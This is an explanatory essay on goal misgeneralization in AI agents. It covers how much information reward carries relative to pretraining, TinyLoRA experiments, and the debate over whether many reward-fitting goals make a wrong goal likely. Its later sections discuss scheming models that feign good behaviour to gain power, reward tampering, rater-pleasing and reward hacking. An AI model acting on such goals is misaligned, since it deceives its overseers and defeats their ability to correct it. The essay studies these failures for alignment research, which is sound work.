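# Whether thin reward-derived goals make goal misgeneralization more or less likely

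## How an agent can get its knowledge and its goal from different training signals

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended, even though the reward in training was correct. Researchers first demonstrated it in small game-playing agents that learned everything they knew from reward. Language-model agents instead get most of their knowledge of the world from predicting enormous amounts of text, and developers then use a much smaller amount of reward to settle what the agents do with that knowledge. Whether this arrangement makes goal misgeneralization more or less likely is an open question, with a serious argument on each side.

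Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and the training algorithm makes well-scored behaviour more frequent. An episode is one complete attempt, such as one run through a maze. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In self-supervised prediction, the network predicts a hidden piece of the data, usually the next word. The data contain the right answer, and there is no reward for achieving anything. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and the ones that come later. Researchers call later situations that differ in this way "out of distribution".

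### Which stage supplies what

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large and varied body of data, which gives it a broad base of information. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train this "base model" on a narrower set of examples, which for an assistant are typically demonstrations of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next, with a reward based on either human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Some developers also add midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on documents.

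A network trained to predict text also learns about the things the text describes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a network can only continue a worked solution to "347 × 28" correctly if it has learned multiplication. Likewise, to continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his ex-colleague is applying for, it has to model what he wants. A base model therefore contains a world model, meaning what a system has learned about how its environment works, including the concepts it uses to describe that environment. These include concepts of people's aims and characters, but no one has yet rewarded the model for pursuing any of those aims.

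Pretraining uses far more data than post-training, which covers everything after pretraining and midtraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an openly documented family of language models, used 5.93 trillion tokens (word pieces) in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. The reward signal is smaller still, because the 45 billion tokens include the demonstrations and a reward is often a single number for a whole answer.

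As a first approximation, pretraining supplies an agent's knowledge and post-training supplies its goals. This approximation is useful, but both parts are somewhat inaccurate.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes add abilities, but what it adds depends heavily on what the base model can already do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the more often a base model solved test problems within a fixed number of attempts, the better it generally did after reinforcement learning. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that some models could reliably carry out each step of a solution but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce. A modest amount of supervised training in combining the steps was enough for them to improve substantially.

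Pretraining seems to provide much of the basis for an agent's goals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. These directions form early in pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant's activity still shifts its behaviour. Marks and colleagues draw on findings like these to argue that pretraining produces a repertoire of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, including its preferences and goals. If they are right, an assistant's values come partly from its pretraining text, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the concern that those values could be a patchwork, including some that nobody intended.

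The stages of post-training also differ in how much they shape a model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training and measured the stance of their answers to 550 value-laden questions. Supervised fine-tuning set the stances quickly. Training one small Llama model on real chat conversations raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points within about a tenth of the training steps. The same base model leaned towards supporting immigration when trained on a different dataset. Subsequent training on preferences between pairs of answers usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets took nearly the same stances. When the pairs did differ in stance, preference training could change the model's stances. Stances in conversation are only a loose proxy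 for goals, and the study did not try to separate out what pretraining contributed.

### Agents trained from scratch

An agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning gets both its knowledge and its goal mainly from reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks this way to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. Such a network starts with no notion of a wall, an enemy or a coin, and it learns to distinguish them only as far as doing so helps it earn reward. If two features of the game always occur together, the agent may never learn to tell them apart.

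Agents trained from scratch can also learn world models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The theorem does not cover an agent that has pursued only one goal, though such an agent may well have a partial model. It differs from a language-model agent in where its concepts came from and how much data it learned them from.

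### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. Developers train an agent on a reward function R, the intended objective, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably but now earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward R′, its behavioural objective. In their best-known case, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end.

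To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Either the policy is an agent, which optimizes some reward function, or it is a "device", a rule that optimizes nothing in particular. Averaging over the possible reward functions R and the possible devices d, each with a prior weight η, gives

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

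A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" computes these probabilities in a gridworld, a toy environment of square cells. For the video-game agents, it shows only that some plausible unintended objective fits their behaviour.

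*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition meant to cover any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, by prompting or brief fine-tuning, gets it to perform the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it performs the corresponding task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and "a little tuning" is vague.

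In practice, Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization differs from Langosco and colleagues' mainly in requiring that the system could have done the intended task. Suppose an agent competently heads for the wrong place and would need long retraining to learn to find the right one. Langosco and colleagues' definition can count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues' definition counts it as a capability failure. The two definitions will rarely disagree about a language model with broad knowledge, since it can usually do the intended task on request.

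Both papers distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure, in which the system stops doing anything sensible. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It skilfully followed its new partner and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them, and did worse than it would have by moving randomly.

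"Follow the partner" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that coincides with the intended one in training but can diverge from it later. Langosco and colleagues treat the existence of a proxy and training varied enough to produce robust abilities as necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Both conditions are easy to meet, but together they aren't sufficient. They argue that whether an agent learns the proxy depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm. They expect proxies to have an advantage when they rely on simpler features than the intended goal or bring reward more often along the way.

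Specification failure is a different problem, in which the reward itself is wrong in training, so a system that learned it exactly would have an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by comparing three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they build into the training signal, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. Specification failure is a gap between the first and second, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the second and third.

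It can be hard to tell whether a real failure comes from goal misgeneralization or from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Its training may have contained few harmful requests, and the proxy "give an informative answer" may never have conflicted with the intended goal. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct. The same difficulty affects proposed remedies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that the reward is reliable in exactly the situations where the proxy and the intended goal diverge, but concedes that real rewards may be wrong in such cases.

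### When it makes sense to speak of a goal

Both definitions depend on a system's behaviour rather than its internals. Shah and colleagues draw on the "intentional stance", the philosophical idea that one may treat a thing as having aims when doing so predicts what it does. They do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire it. On this view, attributing a goal to the system is legitimate to the extent that it helps predict what the system does, especially in situations unlike those in training.

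In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents from scratch to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some were trained on two such objects in succession. They then put the agents in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them new, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They gave each object a score, modelling the chance of an agent choosing A over B as depending only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90% of the time. Training did not force the agents to choose this consistently, so it seems fair to say that these agents had preferences.

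One problem with the behavioural reading is that several goals may fit the same behaviour. The coin agent might have been moving right or moving towards the wall at the end of the level, and researchers needed further experiments to find evidence favouring the first. Another problem is that a system pursuing the intended goal looks exactly the same in training as one that behaves well only to avoid correction. With language models, it is also unclear what the goal belongs to. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to attribute goals to the assistant character that the network simulates and more doubtful to attribute them to the network, but they are unsure whether all of the system's goal-directed behaviour comes from the character.

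### The two arguments and the comparison they need

A goal is thin here if it takes little information to specify once the agent has a world model. The two arguments both start from thinness but lead to opposite conclusions about whether it makes goal misgeneralization more or less likely.

The underdetermination argument is that many goals, including the intended one and various proxies, would have earned the same reward in every training episode. Reward cannot distinguish between them, so which one the agent learns depends on the training process's other biases. On this view, a rich world model only adds more candidate goals.

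According to the pointer argument, pretraining has already taught the system a concept of what its developers want, or something close to it, from far more varied data than any reward signal covers. Reward only has to establish a pointer, meaning whatever in the system makes it use an existing concept as its goal. The goal will then generalize as well as the concept does.

These views conflict less than they appear to, because a concept can generalize very well and still be the wrong one. Whether misgeneralization is more or less likely also depends on the baseline, and there are two reasonable choices. Comparing against an agent trained from scratch on the same task with the same reward isolates the effect of the pretrained world model. Comparing against the same pretrained model given more information from reward isolates the effect of the goal's thinness. A thin goal on a pretrained model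 could misgeneralize less often than the goal of an agent trained from scratch, but more often than it would have with richer reward.

For the comparisons to be fair, "more information from reward" has to mean more proxy-distinguishing episodes, those in which pursuing the proxy earns a different reward from pursuing the intended goal. Extra episodes in which both earn the same reward would not favour either goal. The comparison with an agent trained from scratch also has to hold competence fixed. By definition, an agent that loses its competence in new situations cannot misgeneralize its goal, so pretraining could increase the number of goal failures merely by keeping the agent competent where it would otherwise have had a capability failure. The relevant measure is how often a system pursues the wrong goal among the cases where it remains able to pursue the right one. Existing demonstrations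 are a poor guide to that frequency because researchers designed many of them to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of their own.

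## What makes a goal thin, and how much information reward carries

A goal's thinness is measured by how many bits it takes to specify the goal, given the agent's world model. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one item out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits. If an agent has a million concepts and could adopt any of them as its goal with equal ease, it would take about 20 bits to specify which one it pursues, even if explaining that concept to someone who lacked it would take a book.

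"Thin" could also mean that the agent received little information from reward, or that training changed the network only slightly. Neither is the same as having a short description. "Win at chess" is a short goal for an agent that knows what chess is, but developers might reward a million games before the agent plays well. Most of the information in those rewards would be about how to win, with very little about what the agent is supposed to want.

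### Why an episode yields about one bit

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models with policy-gradient methods. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker scores each one, often with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. It makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage, though there may be thousands of them.

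Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, derives a limit from this. Let τ be the answer, A its advantage, θ the network's parameters and R the reward function, which the learner does not know in advance. The update from one episode is

$$G=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\cdot A.$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that answer more likely. The algorithm can compute it without knowing anything about the reward, so whatever the update reveals about R has to come through A:

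$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)\le\log_2 B.$$

Here, I is the mutual information, or how much the update reduces uncertainty about the reward function. H is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of the advantage, and B is the number of different values the advantage can take. If it can take two values, the limit is one bit per episode, regardless of the length of the answer or the size of the network.

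An episode often yields less than that. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. This equals one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time or 1% of the time. A model that never succeeds gets the same reward for every answer, so all the advantages are zero and it learns nothing. This would explain why some of Qu's models failed to improve.

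When a model is trained on prediction, by contrast, every token provides information. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one in eight, seeing that token provides three bits. Thinking Machines estimates that language-model data usually provides around one bit per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token document would provide about 1,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward for a 1,000-token answer provides at most one bit.

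Thinking Machines acknowledges that the one-bit limit applies to policy-gradient methods and may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. An algorithm that also trained the agent to predict its observations could extract far more information from the same episode. However, the extra information would mostly be about how the environment works, so it would add more to the agent's world model than to its goal.

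### How the reward compares with the size of the update

If reward carries so little information, a small change to the network should be enough to store it. Low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, provide a way to test this. A network consists largely of matrices of numbers called weights. Instead of retraining a weight matrix W, developers freeze it and add a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

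$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where α is a fixed scaling factor, A and B are now the two trained matrices, and the rank r is the width they share. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the reward could have supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research had found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, which would give the adapter room for roughly 6 million bits, far more than the reward could have supplied. Rank-1 adapters learned as well from reward as full fine-tuning did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was trained for 10,400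 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. At one bit per answer, its reward could have supplied at most about 5.3 million bits.

These figures are upper bounds on how much the models could have learned from reward, and nobody has measured how much they did learn. A small update can also have wide effects, because the adapter changes calculations throughout the network. Even a rank-1 adapter can make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to its fine-tuning.

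### Training with thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the update far smaller with a method called TinyLoRA. They first decompose each weight matrix to find the directions along which it has the greatest effect, and keep the top two. They then express the correction to the matrix as

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

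U, Σ and V describe the directions that were kept, and each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which set how much of each random matrix to mix in. Layers can share the same v, so the whole network can have as few as one trained value.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. With reinforcement learning, the model scored 91% when only 13 parameters of 16 bits each (26 bytes in total) were trained, and 95% with 120 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers gave 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

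The size of this gain depends on the model's starting score. Morris and colleagues give 76% in their text, which makes the gain 15 percentage points. But their table of results on several benchmarks lists the same untrained model at 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work, and lists a smaller model with three billion parameters at 76.0%. If 88.2% is the right baseline, reinforcement learning with 13 numbers gained only about three points, and supervised fine-tuning at that size made the model worse. Differences in prompting or scoring might explain why the two starting scores differ.

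The harder benchmarks provide better evidence. Morris and colleagues trained the same model on more difficult problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics questions. Training 13 numbers raised its average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. However, the starting and full fine-tuning scores again come from earlier work.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. This would explain why the result depends on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested TinyLoRA on ten models and also found that the gains varied by model. With four trained parameters,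 reinforcement learning raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score on one mathematics benchmark by 6.9 points, compared with 28.5 points for an ordinary adapter with 81 million parameters. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models of similar size gained at most 1.9 points with four parameters or fewer.

Kulkarni and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are harder to reconcile with the original claim. Even an ordinary adapter improved this model by only 2.9 points on that benchmark. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, about a third of the length Morris and colleagues allowed for the harder problems, which left less room for a model to improve by writing longer answers. Still, the 13-parameter result looks specific to particular models and tasks, since how small an update can be depends on what the model could nearly do beforehand.

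The experiment also illustrates the different meanings of "thin". Training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the data, which makes 90,000 episodes and up to 90,000 bits of reward. The resulting update fits in 208 bits. Those bits are useless without the original network and the fixed random matrices, so they measure the size of the update relative to what was already there. They don't measure how much the behaviour changed, because the same few numbers affect layers throughout the network.

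Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, produced a small update from an even richer signal. They first trained a "teacher" model with an ordinary adapter and reinforcement learning. A "student" with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own answers while the teacher guided it on every token, which gave it far more than one bit per episode. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update was on average almost 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's.

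### Few bits aimed at the task

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information each token provides in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a model well into pretraining gets about 3, because it can already guess much of the text. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems, the model might write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that it writes around a million. He concludes that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

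Ord uses this to argue that reinforcement learning will improve models greatly on the tasks developers train them on and much less on everything else. He calls his figures upper limits, but notes that developers could score partial success, which would provide more than one bit. He also notes that the value of information depends on what it is about. Much of what a model can learn from the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use.

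A strong reply is that prediction provides many bits, but most of them are irrelevant to any particular task, whereas every bit of reward is about whether the model succeeded. Morris and colleagues propose that when a model attempts a problem many times, the features of its answers that contribute to success correlate with higher reward. Irrelevant features, such as the choice between two equally good phrases, appear in successful and unsuccessful answers alike, so their effects tend to cancel out. A demonstration doesn't provide this comparison, so the model has to learn all of its wording, including the parts that make no difference.

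This reply explains how a few thousand bits can greatly improve a model that was already close to succeeding. Reward still couldn't replace pretraining, because a network that had to learn a language from scratch would need far more information than reward supplies. Not every improvement comes from information in the reward, either. Some models improve even when their rewards are random, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that such training reveals nothing about which answers the real checker would accept. Using real scores to choose the best of eight such runs adds at most three bits, though this can change the final score a lot.

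The reply also assumes that the reward is correct. The bits identify whatever raises the reward. If a checker accepts wrong answers that are neatly formatted, repeated attempts will single out neat formatting as effectively as good reasoning, which would be a specification failure. A correct reward has a related problem. A proxy that always accompanies success is as strongly associated with reward as success itself, so no amount of averaging will separate them.

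### Information about reward and information about the goal

The total information in the rewards can therefore be large while the information that distinguishes one goal from another is zero. Suppose an observer is trying to work out from the training record whether the developers were rewarding goal g₁ or goal g₂. The record D contains N episodes τ₁ to τ_N, with rewards r₁ to r_N. By Bayes' rule,

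$$\frac{P(g_1\mid D)}{P(g_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(r_i\mid\tau_i,g_1)}{P(r_i\mid\tau_i,g_2)}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how plausible the two goals were beforehand. Each fraction in the product compares how well the goals predict the reward in one episode. If both goals would earn the same reward in every episode, each of those fractions is 1, and the odds after a million episodes are the same as at the start.

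This matters even if networks don't follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the same network is trained twice with the same random choices, once with rewards for g₁ and once with rewards for g₂. If the rewards match in every episode, every update matches too, and the two runs produce identical networks. The difference between g₁ and g₂ therefore cannot have affected which goal the network ends up with.

In the game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, a million episodes could provide up to a million bits about how to get past obstacles, but none about whether to pursue the coin or the end of the level. Only proxy-distinguishing episodes, such as ones with the coin somewhere else, can provide information about that. If one episode in 100,000 were proxy-distinguishing, a training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would contain about 53 of them, and at one bit each they could provide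 at most 53 bits about which goal the developers intended. If only one in ten million were, the run would more likely than not contain none.

An episode may teach the agent nothing even when the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. If the coin is on the left and the agent always runs right, every attempt fails and earns the same reward, so the advantages are zero. Policy-gradient training can reinforce the intended behaviour only if the agent sometimes tries it and reaches the coin.

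Replacing rewards with demonstrations wouldn't necessarily help. A recording of an expert playing the original levels contains thousands of bits about when to jump and how fast to run, but it fits both goals equally well. A richer training signal makes the goal clearer only if it covers situations where the candidate goals require different behaviour.

A small update doesn't solve this problem either, although it does offer a guarantee of another kind. For rewards between 0 and 1, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's expected reward on new problems is no lower than its average training reward minus

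$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

C is the number of bits needed to describe the update, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. For example, with a 208-bit update, 450,000 problems, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the expected reward would be at most about 1.5 percentage points below the training average. For an adapter with 3 million 16-bit parameters, the same formula subtracts more than 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

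The guarantee covers new problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the end of the level would both satisfy it, since both earn full reward on levels from that distribution. Zhu and colleagues say that their bounds fail when the domain changes, unless developers have labelled data from the new domain.

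## The argument that thin reward leaves the goal undetermined

The underdetermination argument has four premises:

1. Many goals would earn as much reward as the intended goal in every training episode.
2. Reward counts only against goals that earn less in training.
3. A rich world model adds more goals that fit the rewards, such as "do what the rater approves" and "get a high reward".
4. Nothing ensures that training favours the intended goal among those that fit.

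The conclusion is that the agent will probably end up with a wrong goal. This depends mostly on the claim that nothing favours the intended goal, because the other premises show only that a wrong goal is possible.

### How many goals fit the rewards

It is easy to find different goals that fit the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a short forum post, lists some for a game in which an agent scores points by collecting apples while monsters chase it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Training episodes are short and full of monsters. An agent that wanted only apples would soon be eaten, and one that wanted only shields would score nothing. But "collect apples and shields", "collect apples, and shields while there are monsters" and "collect five shields, then apples" might all do about equally well in training. In longer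 test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the last monster was gone, which suggests that it had learned to collect both whether or not there were monsters.

More goals can always be added to such a list. Carlsmith gives another example in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training to gain power later. If developers reward a model for getting gold coins and it never sees any other round gold object in training, "get round gold things" earns full reward too. The abundance of such goals makes the premise almost certainly true, but also weak, since many of the extra goals are harmless. If the model never encounters a round gold object that isn't a coin after training either, it makes no difference which of the two goals it has. The argument works only if some of the goals that fit the reward lead to much worse behaviour in situations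 the agent will face.

Goals that differ only slightly can produce very different behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that mostly credits the final goal but also gives a little credit for an intermediate step. In its main example, an agent that maximizes this reward stays at the intermediate step forever, because trying to move on earns less on average. This is a specification failure, but an agent that learned the same slightly wrong goal from a correct reward would behave the same way.

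Training on reward cannot distinguish between goals that always earn the same reward, because they lead to identical updates. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which language models were trained on multiple-choice questions. The reward was always correct, but the position of an option was correlated with whether it was right. The models' behaviour shifted even though the training data contained no errors. Further training without the position bias reversed the shift, though unevenly.

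Training may also fail to eliminate goals that earn less reward than the intended one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training could settle on a simple but wrong solution even when only the intended behaviour scores best on the training data. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a network might approximate them with something simpler while losing little reward. Breaking every tie in reward between the intended goal and its proxies therefore wouldn't guarantee that the network learns the intended goal.

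### A proof that a wrong goal is possible

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version of this part of the argument. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which, including the agent's decisions and the reward. A distribution σ specifies how likely the variables are to take different values, so a distribution shift is a change in σ. Let S be the set of distributions used in training, U the training objective and Ũ some other goal. Write Π\*(U, σ) for the set of policies that are optimal for U under σ. Training has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if

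$$\Pi^*(U,\sigma)=\Pi^*(\tilde U,\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in S.$$

In other words, the best ways to pursue one goal are also the best ways to pursue the other in every training situation. Ũ is *substantially divergent* from U if there is some distribution σ′ under which everything that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma'}[U]\ll\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\sigma'}[U]\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi^*(\tilde U,\sigma').$$

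An agent is *robustly capable* with respect to a goal on a set of distributions if it follows an optimal policy for that goal under each of them. Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent is robustly capable with respect to U on the training distributions, but on some new distributions is robustly capable with respect to another goal Ũ and does very badly by U. This definition is stricter than those of Langosco and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, which require competent but not optimal behaviour.

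Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent that is robustly capable with respect to U on S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

The proof starts with an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, its policies are also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may output this agent. Because Ũ is substantially divergent, the agent does very badly by U under some distribution outside S. In the coin game, such an agent would always head for the end of the level.

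The lemma depends heavily on its assumption about which agents training could produce. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The lemma therefore shows that developers who don't know how training chooses between the agents can't rule out a bad result, but it doesn't show how probable that result is. If the developers knew that their method strongly favoured U over Ũ, the lemma wouldn't apply, even though the rewards would still fit both.

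Ambiguity is also a weaker condition than equal reward in every episode, because it concerns only the best policies. Suppose one goal is to reach the coin and another is to get as far right as possible. If the coin is at the right-hand end, the same policies are best for both. But an agent that gets stuck halfway would receive nothing under the first reward and partial credit under the second, so an observer could tell from the rewards for its failures which one the developers were using. Training can therefore provide some information about the goal even where the lemma applies, but only until the agent succeeds every time.

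### Goals that come with the world model

An agent that has learned only from the pixels of a simple game has no concept of a rater, so it can't make the rater's approval its goal, but a language model has read about raters, rewards and the training of AI systems. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) describe goals that concern the feedback mechanism itself, such as maximizing the number the human supervisor records, and point out that influencing this mechanism directly can earn high reward under any reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

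More varied training can remove a goal like "go to the end of the level", but not "do what the rating process approves". The rating process assigns the reward, so an agent that aims at its approval earns as much as an equally competent agent with the intended goal when the ratings are right, and more when they are wrong. Developers could add a better-informed rater to catch an agent that was only pleasing the original one, but that rater would be part of the rating process too.

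Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. If the engineer is always right in training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the labels equally well. They come apart on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves two results about such cases:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. This is a specification failure.
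- If the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce one that gives the evaluator's answer. This is goal misgeneralization.

Ordinary proxies can also persist through varied training. Ngo and colleagues expect agents to be more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, and note that many real tasks involve acquiring resources. Training on a wide range of such tasks could reinforce resource acquisition as a goal in itself, even if every reward were correct.

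### From many wrong goals to a likely wrong goal

One argument is that training will probably produce a wrong goal, because far more wrong goals than right ones fit the rewards. The most detailed debate about this kind of reasoning concerns schemers, which in Carlsmith's report are models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to earn high reward, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do so. A "strict" counting argument concludes that training will probably select a schemer, because schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that earn high reward. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, which is that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training won't produce one.

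Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit, matching their training examples but failing on new ones. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer on all 992 training problems. The fraction of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Networks trained on this task do generalize, although the counting argument would predict that they fail on new problems.

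This happens even though networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did about as well as random guessing on new examples. Many had weights close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which had 98.5% accuracy on new examples. Larger networks can represent more bad functions, yet they usually generalize better.

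Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing is known to favour any of them. The principle gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. The probability that the agent learns the intended goal is one half if the only options are that it does or doesn't, but about one in a thousand if a thousand wrong goals are listed separately. No division of goals is clearly correct, because anyone can split a goal into endless variants, such as coins, round gold things, or coins collected before a certain date.

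Carlsmith replied with an analogy in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. Bob went to a restaurant in a city that has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob also went golfing, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong answer about his leisure activities, but that alone is little evidence about where he ate. Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to give substantial weight to overfitting before anyone knew how networks behaved. That estimate turned out to be wrong, but this doesn't show that the same kind of estimate is unreasonable elsewhere.

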